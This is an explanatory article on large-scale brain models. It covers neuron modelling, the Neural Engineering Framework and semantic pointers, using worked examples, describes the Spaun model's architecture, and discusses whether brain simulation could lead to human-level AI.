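# Spaun, Large-Scale Brain Models and Whether Brain Simulation Can Lead to Human-Level AI

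## What brain models are and what is claimed for them

A brain model is a computer program that reproduces some part of a nervous system, such as its cells, the connections between them, the electrical activity that travels along those connections, or the tasks that the activity accomplishes. Models range from a single cell to as many cells as a human brain contains, though the largest are heavily simplified. Most are used in neuroscience to try out ideas that would be hard to test in a living animal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also mentions hopes for a fast testing ground for psychiatric and neurological treatments, and for AI systems whose architecture mirrors the human brain's.

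Human-level AI means a system that can do most cognitive work about as well as a skilled person. Whether brain models could lead to it is disputed. One such model is Spaun, a simulated brain of 2.5 million neurons. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, 2012) presented it as a link between brain activity and behaviour. Spaun takes in images of digits, works out an answer and writes it with a simulated arm.

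### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. It receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along a longer fibre called the axon. In most neurons that signal is a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. One neuron's spikes all look much alike, so the information is in their timing and frequency.

A synapse is the junction where a branch of the axon meets another cell. A spike arriving there releases a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, that slightly changes the voltage across the next cell's membrane. Excitatory synapses push that voltage towards the level at which the cell spikes, and inhibitory synapses push it away. As Zhang (2019) explains in *Basic Neural Units of the Brain*, these changes add up, and the cell spikes when the total passes a threshold.

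Synapses differ in strength, which modellers represent as a number called a weight. In a living brain, these strengths change with experience. Lasting change of this kind is called plasticity and is the main basis of learning. Many models leave it out and run with fixed weights.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

For large networks, the usual way to turn all this into a program is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the cell as a single point that adds up its input, loses some of it over time and spikes at a threshold. One equation covers everything except the spike:

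$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{rest}) + R\,I$$

$V$ is the voltage across the membrane, $V_{rest}$ is the voltage it settles to without input, $I$ is the incoming current and $R$ is the membrane's resistance. The time constant $\tau$ sets how fast the effect of past input fades. The first term on the right is the leak, which always pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the second is the input. Spikes are handled by a separate rule. When $V$ reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and sets $V$ to a reset value, usually holding it there for a few milliseconds.

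A computer solves the equation in small steps. For example, a neuron might rest at −70 millivolts, have a threshold of −50, a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a resistance of 10 megaohms, and receive a steady current of 2.5 nanoamperes. The input term is 25 millivolts. When the voltage is −60, the leak term is −10 and the two terms sum to 15, so over one millisecond the voltage rises by 15 × 1/20, or 0.75 millivolts, to −59.25. On the next step the leak is slightly stronger, so the voltage rises slightly less. Starting from rest, the voltage takes about 32 milliseconds to reach −50. The neuron then spikes, drops back to −70 and starts again, so it fires roughly 30 times a second. With a current of 1.9 nanoamperes, the voltage would level off at −51 and the neuron would never fire.

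In a network, the current comes from other neurons. Each arriving spike adds a brief pulse, positive from an excitatory synapse and negative from an inhibitory one. The size of the pulse depends on the synapse's weight.

This model is attractive because it needs little computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron for each simulated millisecond. But the equation leaves out the cell's shape and the separate channels through which sodium, potassium and other ions flow, and in this basic form it cannot produce the bursts of spikes that some real neurons fire. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which includes those ion currents, needs from a few hundred operations to well over a thousand. Multi-compartment models add more detail by dividing the neuron into segments, sometimes thousands of them, each with its own voltage. Spaun's builders used leaky integrate-and-fire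 neurons throughout for computational efficiency, according to the supplement to *A large-scale model of the functioning brain*.

### How large brains are

Four animals come up again and again in this field. These are the counts that Zanichelli and colleagues give:

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*), whole body | 300 | about 5,000 chemical synapses |
| Adult fruit fly, brain | about 140,000 | more than 50 million |
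| Mouse, brain | 63–70 million | no whole-brain count |
| Human, brain | about 86 billion | 100–1,000 trillion |

Only the worm and the fly have a finished connectome, a map of all the neurons and the connections between them. For the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It holds about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's brain, but software has found 523 million synapses in it, about ten times the fly's total. The number of synapses in the human brain is uncertain by a factor of ten. The most reliable estimate is for the neocortex alone, at 164 trillion, give or take 17 percent.

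Neuron counts are a poor guide to ability. An elephant has an estimated 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human. About 69 billion of the 86 billion human neurons are in the cerebellum, which takes up a tenth of the brain's volume, and only 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. Spaun has more neurons than a fly and fewer than a mouse. It can complete a number series, which no fly can do, but it lacks almost all the abilities that keep a fly alive.

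### Three kinds of model

Spaun is a functional brain model. The builders of such a model first decide what tasks it has to perform, such as recognising a digit or holding a list in memory. They then use what anatomists know about the corresponding brain areas to organise simulated neurons into parts that divide the work as the brain does. The model works if it performs the tasks, but it succeeds as an account of the brain only if its errors, timing and firing patterns also resemble those of people or animals.

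A detailed simulation starts from brain tissue. Its builders reproduce the shapes of neurons, their electrical currents and their connections, and expect function to follow if the parts are right. The best-known attempt is the Blue Brain Project, which modelled pieces of rat cortex. Such a model succeeds if the simulated tissue reacts as real tissue does in experiments that its builders did not use to tune it.

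A whole brain emulation is a copy of a brain's causal workings, accurate enough to behave as the original would and for the same internal reasons. Matching past behaviour is not enough. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If the model were asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

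According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, an emulation would have to include the wiring diagram, some cells other than neurons, modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity. No existing model has all of these.

Authors use "simulation" in different senses, and even one author can be inconsistent. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word for models that match a system's outputs without necessarily sharing its causes. Neuroscientists often use it for any numerical model of neurons, and "detailed simulation" follows this broader usage. In the essay, Schons denies that large language models are brain simulators, but in an interview with the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, Schons said that in a sense they are.

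Deciding how much detail these models need is harder than deciding what to call them. Miłkowski (2015), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, argues that an explanatory model should contain only the detail that makes a causal difference. That seems right, but nobody knows which details make a difference. The candidates include glia (cells that surround and support neurons), neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits respond) and the particular proteins at each synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can answer the question.

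### Why activity is not behaviour

Making simulated neurons fire in a brain-like way is fairly easy. A few thousand leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, connected at random with excitation and inhibition in balance, will fire irregularly at a few spikes a second, much as neurons in the cortex do. But such a network doesn't recognise or remember anything. To produce behaviour, a model also needs a way to turn images or sounds into spikes, connections that transform those spikes usefully, and a way to turn the result into movement or speech.

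In *Building a Behaving Brain*, Eliasmith complains that the giant brain simulations of the early 2010s "do not remember, see, move, or learn". IBM's SyNAPSE project had announced a network of 500 billion simple neurons, several times the human number, and the European Human Brain Project planned to model each cell in great detail. Eliasmith (2014), in *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models*, adds that the lack of behaviour makes such models hard to check, because much of what scientists know about the brain concerns perception, thought and movement. Eliasmith was promoting a rival approach, but the criticism is still valid.

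A more recent model shows that size has not removed the problem. Researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors. They had no human connectome, so they estimated the wiring from brain scans, then adjusted the model until its activity resembled fMRI recordings, which track blood oxygen, of a person doing a visual task. The correlation across the cortex reached 0.75, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. This is a real engineering feat but weak evidence about mechanism, because an fMRI signal averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons and many different wirings could produce the same average. The team also trained the model to predict how participants rated emotional images, with a correlation of about 0.66. This is closer to behaviour, but the model is still far from a system that could look at a picture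 and act on what it saw.

Good behaviour also doesn't prove that a model works like a brain. A pocket calculator adds correctly but works nothing like one. This hardly matters to someone who only wants human-level AI, but it is a serious problem for a neuroscientist, so Eliasmith compares Spaun with neural recordings from animals as well as with human test scores.

### Five views on the route to human-level AI

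Human-level AI is defined by ability, so it need not be conscious or resemble a brain. Even a faithful copy of a brain would not automatically qualify, because a perfect emulation of a newborn baby would be far less capable than a skilled adult. People who disagree about how useful brain models are for reaching human-level AI mostly hold one of five views.

- Build the functions. Work out what the brain's parts do and how they cooperate, then make simulated neurons do the same. Eliasmith thinks people are versatile because their brains can combine the same specialised areas in different ways for different tasks, and that machines could gain from learning how.
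- Simulate the tissue. Reproduce neurons and their connections in enough biological detail, and intelligent function should appear without anyone having to design it.
- Copy a brain. Scan an existing brain, measure how its cells behave and run the result on a computer. Nobody would need to understand intelligence first, since the original already has it.
- Borrow the principles. Study brains for ideas about learning, memory or energy use, and put those ideas into artificial systems that need not contain anything like a biological neuron.
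- Leave the brain aside. Engineers can reach the goal with whatever methods work, much as aircraft designers managed without feathers or flapping wings.

The views can be combined. Someone could borrow principles today and still expect emulation to succeed eventually.

### Possible in principle, or practical?

People often confuse the question of whether simulating a brain could in principle produce human-level AI with the question of whether it is a sensible way to achieve that.

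The argument that brain simulation could in principle lead to human-level AI is that human thought comes from physical processes in the brain and body, and a computer that reproduces those processes closely enough should be able to do the same cognitive work. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to deny one of those two premises, for instance by holding that no computer can reproduce some essential process. The argument doesn't specify how detailed the simulation must be. If it had to include every atom, the approach would still be possible in principle but useless in practice, because detailed simulations of molecules typically cover billionths of a second or less, and even powerful hardware extends that to only a few millionths.

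Whether brain simulation is a practical route to human-level AI depends on data, money, hardware and time, and on how quickly other routes progress. Even if it were certain to work in 2070, it would be a poor route if another method got there decades sooner. Schons guesses that the first human emulation could come by the late 2040s, provided that researchers first succeed with an animal of under a million neurons, but allows that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. In May 2026 the Allen Institute also described human emulation as probably a few decades away. The institute was presenting the survey that Schons led and one of its own scientists helped to write, so this is not really an independent estimate.

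The two questions are easy to confuse. The human brain proves that a physical system can have human-level intelligence, which supports the claim that brain simulation could work but gives no reason to expect it to succeed before other approaches. Critics point out that nobody has a working emulation even of the worm, which has 300 neurons, forty years after its wiring diagram was published. Schons blames a lack of data. The worm twists and swings its head so much that the best recordings capture only about half its neurons, and fewer than a third when it moves freely. If that explanation is right, the failure to emulate the worm is a serious reason to expect emulation to take a long time, but almost no evidence that it is impossible.

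## How to make spiking neurons compute: the Neural Engineering Framework and semantic pointers

The Neural Engineering Framework (NEF) is a method for calculating the connections that simulated neurons need to perform tasks. Neurons connected at random produce activity but no behaviour. Eliasmith and Charles H. Anderson set out the NEF in their 2003 book, *Neural Engineering*, and Spaun's builders relied on it.

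With the NEF, a modeller decides which quantity each group of neurons should represent and what each connection between groups should compute. The method then calculates the strength of every synapse. Stewart (2012), in *A Technical Overview of the Neural Engineering Framework*, calls it a neural compiler, by analogy with software that turns a programmer's high-level instructions into low-level ones that a particular chip can run.

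The quantities are vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and the length of the list is the vector's dimension. A single number could be the horizontal position of an object, which neurons in one part of a monkey's cortex track even after the object disappears. Two numbers can describe the direction of an arm movement across a table, and several hundred are enough to represent a word. A group normally has far more neurons than its vector has dimensions.

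### Encoding: from a vector to spikes

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, a graph of how fast it fires in response to different stimuli. Dumont, Stöckel and colleagues (2023), in *Biologically-Based Computation*, illustrate this with Hubel and Wiesel's classic experiment on the visual cortex, where the stimulus was a bar of light and a neuron's firing depended on the bar's angle. The NEF generalises the idea. Every neuron has a preferred direction, which is the direction of the vector that makes it fire fastest. The firing rate of neuron $i$ is

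$$a_i(\mathbf{x}) = G\left[\alpha_i\,(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}) + J_i^{bias}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector to represent and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the neuron's preferred direction, also called the encoder. The dot product $\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$ multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so it is large when the two vectors point the same way. The gain $\alpha_i$ sets how strongly the neuron reacts, and the bias $J_i^{bias}$ is a constant background current. Everything inside the brackets is the current flowing into the cell. $G$ is the neuron model that turns that current into spikes, and Spaun uses the leaky integrate-and-fire model.

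The example neuron in the previous section needed more than 2 nanoamperes to fire. Suppose it has the preferred direction (1, 0), a gain of 0.5 nanoamperes and a bias of 2 nanoamperes. The vector (1, 0) then produces a current of 2.5 nanoamperes and about 30 spikes a second. The vector (0.6, 0.8) produces 2.3 nanoamperes and about 25 spikes a second. The vector (0, 1) is at right angles to the preferred direction, so it adds nothing to the bias. The current stays at 2 nanoamperes and the neuron doesn't fire.

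One neuron can't identify the vector on its own, since (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) give it the same current, but a group can if its neurons differ. Modellers usually draw the preferred directions, gains and biases at random, within ranges that suit the brain area. According to *An introduction to brain building*, a draft book chapter by Eliasmith, experimenters similarly report that no two neurons seem to respond in the same way.

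### Decoding: from spikes back to a vector

The spikes represent the vector only if something can recover it from them. The NEF gives each neuron a fixed decoder $\mathbf{d}_i$, multiplies it by the neuron's activity and adds up the results across the group:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i a_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The best decoders are those that make the estimate $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as close as possible to $\mathbf{x}$ over the whole range of vectors that the group has to represent. "Close" means the smallest squared error:

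$$E = \frac{1}{2}\int \Big[\mathbf{x} - \sum_i a_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big]^2 d\mathbf{x}$$

This is ordinary linear regression. The program picks a set of sample vectors, works out how fast each neuron would fire for each of them, and solves for the decoders. Eliasmith reports that Spaun needed at most 5,000 sample points for each regression, and that solving it took several orders of magnitude less computation than training a spiking network to compute the same function.

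Neurons in a running network send spikes rather than steady firing rates, so the sum has to be smoothed over time, which synapses already do. Each spike produces a current in the receiving cell that fades over about 10 milliseconds at one common type of excitatory synapse (AMPA) and about 50 milliseconds at a slower type (NMDA). Many of these overlapping currents add up to roughly the value that the rates would give, with some ripple.

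To compute a function $f(\mathbf{x})$, the modeller replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with $f(\mathbf{x})$ in the error formula and solves for a second set of decoders, $\mathbf{d}_i^f$. The neurons' activity stays the same. Nengo's *NEF summary*, a tutorial for the free software that runs Spaun, demonstrates this with 30 neurons and a randomly varying signal. One set of decoders gives the signal and another gives its square, using the same spikes.

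### An example with two neurons

Two simplified neurons are enough to see how this works. They output a firing rate directly, without spikes, and they represent a single number $x$ between −1 and 1. One has the preferred direction +1 and the other −1, both with a gain of 1 and no bias:

$$a_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad a_2 = \max(0, -x)$$

When $x$ is 0.6 the rates are 0.6 and 0, and when $x$ is −0.6 they are 0 and 0.6. The decoders (1, −1) give $a_1 - a_2$, which is exactly $x$. The decoders (1, 1) give $a_1 + a_2$, which is exactly $|x|$, or $x$ without its sign.

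The square of $x$ is harder. It is the same for $x$ and $-x$, so the two decoders must be equal, and the best the pair can do is some multiple $c$ of $|x|$. Minimising the squared error gives

$$c = \frac{\int_0^1 x^3\,dx}{\int_0^1 x^2\,dx} = \frac{1/4}{1/3} = 0.75$$

At $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ the estimate is 0.75 when it should be 1. Nearer zero it is too high, by as much as 0.14. No choice of decoders can fix this, because two straight lines that meet at zero can't follow a curve.

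Adding neurons makes the estimate more accurate. Suppose we add a second pair, one that starts firing when $x$ rises above 0.5 and one that starts when it falls below −0.5. The estimate can now bend at ±0.5 as well as at zero. The best decoders are about 0.39 for the first pair and 1.14 for the second. The error at the ends drops from 0.25 to 0.04, and the largest error anywhere is about 0.05. Each additional neuron with a different starting point allows another bend.

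Nengo's *The NEF algorithm* does the same thing with spikes, in a short program that needs no special simulation software. Fifty leaky integrate-and-fire neurons receive a slow sine wave and pass its square to a second group of 40. The output lags by about a fifth of a second because the signal passes through two synaptic filters of 100 milliseconds each. After correcting for that lag, the printed values are within about 0.07 of the true square.

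Adding neurons reduces error at a rate that depends on the error's source. Crawford, Gingerich and Eliasmith (2013), in *Biologically Plausible, Human-scale Knowledge Representation*, state that the typical (root mean square) error is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. This holds for the kind of misfit in the example above. Error from independent random noise falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of neurons, so halving it takes four times as many neurons.

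### From decoders to connection weights

Suppose group A represents $\mathbf{x}$ and group B should represent $\mathbf{y} = f(\mathbf{x})$. By the encoding equation, neuron $j$ in group B needs an input current of $\alpha_j(\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{y})$ on top of its bias. Group A supplies an estimate of $\mathbf{y}$, namely $\sum_i a_i\mathbf{d}_i^f$. Putting this estimate into the expression for the current gives a sum over the neurons in A, each multiplied by a fixed number. That number is the connection weight:

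$$\omega_{ij} = \alpha_j\,(\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_i^f)$$

So a weight is the product of the sending neuron's decoder and the receiving neuron's gain and encoder. Suppose the two neurons from the example connect to a neuron with the preferred direction −1 and a gain of 2. The weights are −2 and 2 to transmit $x$, and −2 and −2 to transmit $|x|$. When $x$ is −0.5, only the second neuron fires, at 0.5, and with the first set of weights it delivers a current of 1. The encoding equation gives the same current, 2 × (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.

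Once the program has the weights, it no longer needs the decoders. No part of the simulated brain reads out a vector and passes it on, so *An introduction to brain building* treats decoders as theoretical constructs with no directly observable counterpart. Using decoders does save computation, however. Two groups of 1,000 neurons each that represent two-dimensional vectors have a million connections between them, but a simulator can store all their weights as 2,000 numbers for the decoders and 2,000 for the encoders.

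The basic calculation is biologically unrealistic in some ways. It lets one neuron excite some of its targets and inhibit others, which most real neurons don't do. Dumont and colleagues describe versions that constrain the signs of the weights. The calculation also assumes that each neuron already has the tuning the modeller assigned to it. In practice the tuning is always slightly off, so the weights are good but not the best possible for the whole network. Finally, the calculation finds the weights by solving a regression problem in one step, which the brain doesn't do. How the brain could learn such weights is a separate question.

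Connections are also limited in what they can compute, and multiplication is the most important case. If some neurons in a group respond only to $x_1$ and the rest only to $x_2$, then any weighted sum of their activity is a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$, and no such sum equals $x_1x_2$, so some neurons have to respond to both. For instance, a group with preferred directions along the diagonals can supply $(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $(x_1-x_2)^2$, whose difference is $4x_1x_2$. Dumont and colleagues note that a more realistic model of dendrites partly removes this restriction.

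High dimensions bring another problem, because the number of directions a group of neurons has to cover grows exponentially with the dimension. Modellers usually avoid this by splitting a long vector into short pieces and giving each piece its own small group.

### Dynamics: memory and rhythm

The connections so far run forwards, from one group to the next. If a group also connects to itself, its present state affects its future state, and it can remember things or produce rhythms. The modeller describes the desired behaviour as a differential equation,

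$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + g(u)$$

where $x$ is the value that the group represents and $u$ is an input from outside. The difficulty is that synapses have dynamics of their own. A synapse with time constant $\tau$ delivers a smoothed version of what it receives, and without input that signal decays. If the recurrent connection, from the group to itself, computes $r(x)$ and the input connection computes $s(u)$, the represented value follows

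$$\tau\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + r(x) + s(u)$$

Multiplying the desired equation by $\tau$ and comparing the two gives

$$r(x) = \tau f(x) + x, \qquad s(u) = \tau g(u)$$

The extra $x$ in the recurrent connection cancels the synapse's decay. The factor $\tau$ is there because a slow synapse spreads the effect of each input over a longer time.

The simplest useful case is a memory, which should stay constant without input and add up any input that arrives. That means $f(x) = 0$ and $g(u) = u$, so the recurrent connection computes $x$ and the input connection computes $\tau u$. With 50-millisecond synapses, $\tau$ is 0.05 seconds. An input of 1 that lasts half a second raises the stored value from 0 to 0.5, where it stays after the input stops.

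A stored value stays constant only if the recurrent connection is accurate. Suppose decoding errors make the connection compute $1.01x$ instead of $x$. With the 50-millisecond synapses in Spaun's recurrent connections, the value grows at a rate of $0.01x/0.05$, or $0.2x$, per second, so it is 22 percent larger after one second. With 10-millisecond synapses, it would grow to 2.7 times its size in that time. Real decoding errors vary with $x$, so a stored value more often drifts to a nearby value where the error is zero and stops there.

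A memory that only adds its inputs is of little use, because a person who hears "cat" and later "dog" should not remember the sum of the two. *An introduction to brain building* adds a control signal $c$, so that $dx/dt = cx + u$. When $c$ is zero, the memory holds its value, and when $c$ is negative, the value decays towards zero. With $c = -10$ and 50-millisecond synapses, the recurrent connection computes $0.5x$, and most of the stored value is gone after a tenth of a second. Because $cx$ is a product, the neurons have to represent $x$ and $c$ together as a two-dimensional vector.

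For linear systems with several dimensions, the same rule holds with matrices. If the desired dynamics are $d\mathbf{x}/dt = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{B}\mathbf{u}$, then the recurrent matrix is $\tau\mathbf{A} + \mathbf{I}$ and the input matrix is $\tau\mathbf{B}$, as University of Waterloo's *Principle 3* sets out. ($\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.) One of Nengo's examples is an oscillator of 200 neurons with 100-millisecond synapses and the recurrent matrix

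$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Subtracting the identity matrix and dividing by 0.1 gives a rotation at 10 radians a second. The two represented numbers therefore trace a circle about 1.6 times a second. Models of walking and swimming need this kind of rhythm.

All this assumes that a synaptic current starts at once and then decays exponentially. *Methods for applying the Neural Engineering Framework to neuromorphic hardware* (2017) extends the rule to synapses with a delay and to simulations that advance in discrete steps. In such simulations, the correction can make the dynamics much more accurate. This work on dynamics also led to the Legendre Memory Unit, a component for machine learning.

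### Semantic pointers

The Semantic Pointer Architecture (SPA), on which Spaun is built, is Eliasmith's proposal for what the vectors in a brain represent. Its main idea is the semantic pointer, a compressed vector that stands for richer information and can be partly expanded back into it.

The term "semantic pointer" comes from computing, where a pointer is the address of some data in memory. Programs pass pointers around because they are much shorter than the data. But you can't tell from an address what is stored there, and two nearly identical documents can have unrelated addresses. A semantic pointer is computed from the data it represents, so similar things tend to have similar pointers. For example, Spaun compresses a 784-pixel image of a digit into 50 numbers, and can compare or store them without going back to the pixels.

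Compression of this kind handles single items. Thought also needs structure, such as the order of a list or who did what to whom, and adding vectors loses it. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, gives the example of a red circle and a blue triangle. If each object is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, the scene has the same total as one with a blue circle and a red triangle.

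The remedy is binding, which combines two vectors into a third in such a way that either can later be recovered approximately. An earlier method, the tensor product, multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Two vectors of 500 numbers then produce one of 250,000, and binding that to something else produces 125 million. Plate's method, circular convolution, adds up these products in groups so that the result is no longer than the originals. For two vectors $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries, numbered from 0, entry $j$ of the result is

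$$(\mathbf{c}\circledast\mathbf{x})_j = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} c_k\,x_{j-k}$$

where positions wrap around, so that the place before the first entry is the last. With three entries, the first entry of the result is $c_0x_0 + c_1x_2 + c_2x_1$.

To unbind, one convolves the result with an approximate inverse of $\mathbf{c}$, formed by keeping the first entry of $\mathbf{c}$ and reversing the order of the rest. For $(c_0, c_1, c_2)$ it is $(c_0, c_2, c_1)$. Gosmann and Eliasmith also require binding and unbinding to distribute over addition, so that a program can add several bound pairs into one vector and still recover items from it. Unbinding with one member of a pair gives an approximate copy of the other, plus noise from the remaining pairs.

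Neurons can compute a circular convolution with the methods above. A Fourier transform turns the convolution into separate multiplications. The transform is linear, so the connection weights can implement it, and each multiplication needs only a small group of neurons that respond to two numbers at once.

### A list memory in three dimensions

Spaun stores a list by binding each item to a vector for its position and adding up the results. The vector for position 1 is a base vector, and the vector for each later position is the previous one convolved with the base. A toy version with three-dimensional vectors can be worked out by hand.

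Let the base be (0, 1, 0). Convolving any vector with this base moves every entry one place to the right, and the last entry wraps around to the front. Position 1 is the base itself, and position 2 is (0, 0, 1), which moves entries two places. The list has two items, A = (1, 2, 0) followed by B = (0, 1, 1).

Binding A to position 1 gives (0, 1, 2), and binding B to position 2 gives (1, 1, 0). Their sum, (1, 2, 2), is the memory trace, a single vector that holds the whole list.

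To find the first item, we unbind position 1 by moving the entries of the trace one place back to the left. This gives (2, 2, 1), which is A plus a scrambled B, (1, 0, 1). Unbinding position 2 gives (2, 1, 2), which is B plus a scrambled A, (2, 0, 1).

Neither result matches an item exactly, so the last step is to find the most similar one. This means scaling each item to length 1 (dividing A by √5 and B by √2) and taking its dot product with the result.

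| Position | Result of unbinding | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Closest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2, 1) | 2.68 | 2.12 | A |
| 2 | (2, 1, 2) | 1.79 | 2.12 | B |

Both items come back correctly despite the interference. The scores have to be scaled because A is the longer vector. Without scaling, the scores for position 2 would be 4 for A and 3 for B, and the memory would wrongly return A.

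### Clean-up, and why real models use hundreds of dimensions

Clean-up replaces a noisy vector with the closest known item. It needs a second memory that holds every item the system might have to produce. Plate explains that the trace contains enough information to recognise its items but too little to reconstruct them. Identifying three pairs from a vocabulary of 1,024 items takes at most 60 bits, since each of the six items needs 10. Storing six full vectors would take far more bits, and Plate judges that a trace with 512 entries can store three such pairs comfortably.

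The toy memory works by a narrow margin and would soon fail. Its fourth position would be (0, 1, 0), the same as its first. Its items are also too alike, since three dimensions allow only three directions at right angles to one another.

High dimensions solve both problems. The dot product of two random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions averages zero, with a typical deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. That deviation is 0.58 in three dimensions, so unrelated items often look similar, but only 0.04 in 512 dimensions. If a list of five random items has suitable position vectors, unbinding one position then gives a score of about 1 for the correct item and about 0 for any other, give or take 0.1. Even among 100,000 wrong candidates, the highest score would rarely exceed 0.5. Plate says such memories typically use hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

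For the base vectors, Spaun uses random *unitary* vectors, whose inverses are exact. The inverse of an ordinary random vector is only approximate, which adds more noise. Unitary vectors also keep their length under repeated convolution, so later positions don't grow or fade. The toy base (0, 1, 0) is unitary too, so all the interference in the example came from the other item.

Crawford and colleagues tested whether binding and clean-up would work with a vocabulary as large as an adult's. They took 117,659 concepts from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and gave each a random vector of 512 numbers and a second vector that stored its relations to other concepts. For "dog", this second vector is the sum of "is a" bound to "canine" and "part of" bound to "pack". Unbinding "is a" from it gives a noisy version of "canine". The clean-up network then had to identify the noisy vector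 as "canine" and return the vector that stores the relations of "canine".

The clean-up network gives each concept about 20 neurons, with the concept's vector as their preferred direction. These neurons fire strongly only if the noisy input resembles that vector, and their output connections produce the stored answer. The whole model has 2.5 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, about as many as Spaun. Clean-up uses 94 percent of them, while binding uses only 51,400. The model was right on all 2,000 single lookups. It scored 99.6 percent on identifying which concept filled a given role in a randomly generated sentence, and 95.5 percent on following chains of "is a" links, where each answer becomes the next query.

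Crawford and colleagues estimate that this many neurons would occupy 14.7 square millimetres of cortex, against roughly 500 square centimetres for rival schemes. The team also estimated the rivals' figures, but the gap is more than a thousandfold, so even quite large errors would not close it. The experiment is good evidence that brains have enough neurons for this kind of memory, but much weaker evidence that they use it. The clean-up network is in effect a lookup table with a dedicated set of cells for each concept, and the experimenters filled it from a database. They also left out the neural circuits that would select the next question.

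Circular convolution gives the same result whichever vector comes first, which makes some nested structures ambiguous. Plate notes that when one event is part of another event of the same kind, the agent of the object can be confused with the object of the agent. Variants in which order matters avoid this ambiguity.

### What the framework leaves open

Given enough suitable neurons, the NEF can implement almost any function. That makes it a good tool for building models, but it also means a working NEF model is weak evidence about the brain. *An introduction to brain building* describes the NEF as "about how brains compute, not what they compute".

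A modeller could just as well build the list memory by giving each item its own group of neurons, and some psychologists think human working memory has slots of this kind. The NEF could be used to find connection weights for either design, and both would repeat a short list correctly. Researchers would have to choose between them by looking at how accuracy falls as lists get longer, or at how neural activity changes as each item arrives.

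A modeler therefore has to divide a task into functions before using the NEF, and Dumont and colleagues acknowledge that a poor division produces a poor model. They see an advantage in this, since each model then tests a theory about how brains break tasks down. The SPA is one such theory. The NEF does not solve the harder part of reaching human-level AI this way, which is finding the right functions.

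## Spaun: eight tasks performed by one simulated brain

Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada built Spaun (Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network) mostly from existing parts. *Spaun 2.0* (Choo, 2018) describes the original model as six earlier cognitive models joined into one. Each of those models did one kind of thing, such as remembering a list or choosing between actions. Spaun performs eight tasks in any order, without adjustment between them. Eliasmith and six co-authors therefore presented it mainly as a model of how a brain coordinates its parts, and secondarily as an account of any single task.

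### The eye, the arm and the parts in between

Spaun has one eye, which can't move, and one arm with two joints. The eye receives images of 28 by 28 pixels, each shown for 150 milliseconds and followed by a blank of the same length. The images contain the digits 0 to 9, the letters A, P and K, square brackets and a question mark. An A followed by a digit from 0 to 7 sets the task, brackets enclose the items to work on, and the question mark signals that an answer is due. Spaun can answer only by drawing with its arm. The simulated arm has mass, length and inertia, so Spaun has to apply suitable forces at the joints.

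Three hierarchies, five subsystems and a circuit for selecting actions connect Spaun's eye to its arm. A hierarchy here is a part of the model that compresses information into a shorter or simpler form, or expands it again.

| Part | What it does | Brain area it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Visual hierarchy | Compresses an image into 50 numbers | Visual areas, from V1 to inferior temporal cortex |
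| Working memory hierarchy | Holds lists, single items and the current task | Parietal and prefrontal cortex |
| Motor hierarchy | Expands a short command into joint forces | Motor cortex |
| Information encoding | Converts the look of a digit into the concept of a number | Anterior inferior temporal cortex |
| Transformation calculation | Finds the relation between two stored items | Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex |
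| Reward evaluation | Detects whether a choice earned a reward | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Information decoding | Extracts single items from a stored list | Prefrontal cortex |
| Motor processing | Prepares and times movements | Premotor cortex |
| Action selection | Controls which parts exchange information | Basal ganglia, with the thalamus |

In *Building a Behaving Brain*, Eliasmith says Spaun covers about 20 of the roughly 1,000 brain areas that anatomists distinguish. Each part is used in several tasks, except reward evaluation, which only the gambling task needs. For example, Spaun also uses its list memory to answer questions and complete patterns.

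That sharing requires something to open and close routes between the parts. In Spaun, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, do this. *Spaun* (Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith, 2012) describes the circuit as a set of if-then rules. Typically, if one cortical area holds a vector close to **a** and another holds one close to **b**, the circuit sends the vector **c** to a third area and opens a route between two more. The modellers write the rules, and the NEF converts them into connection weights.

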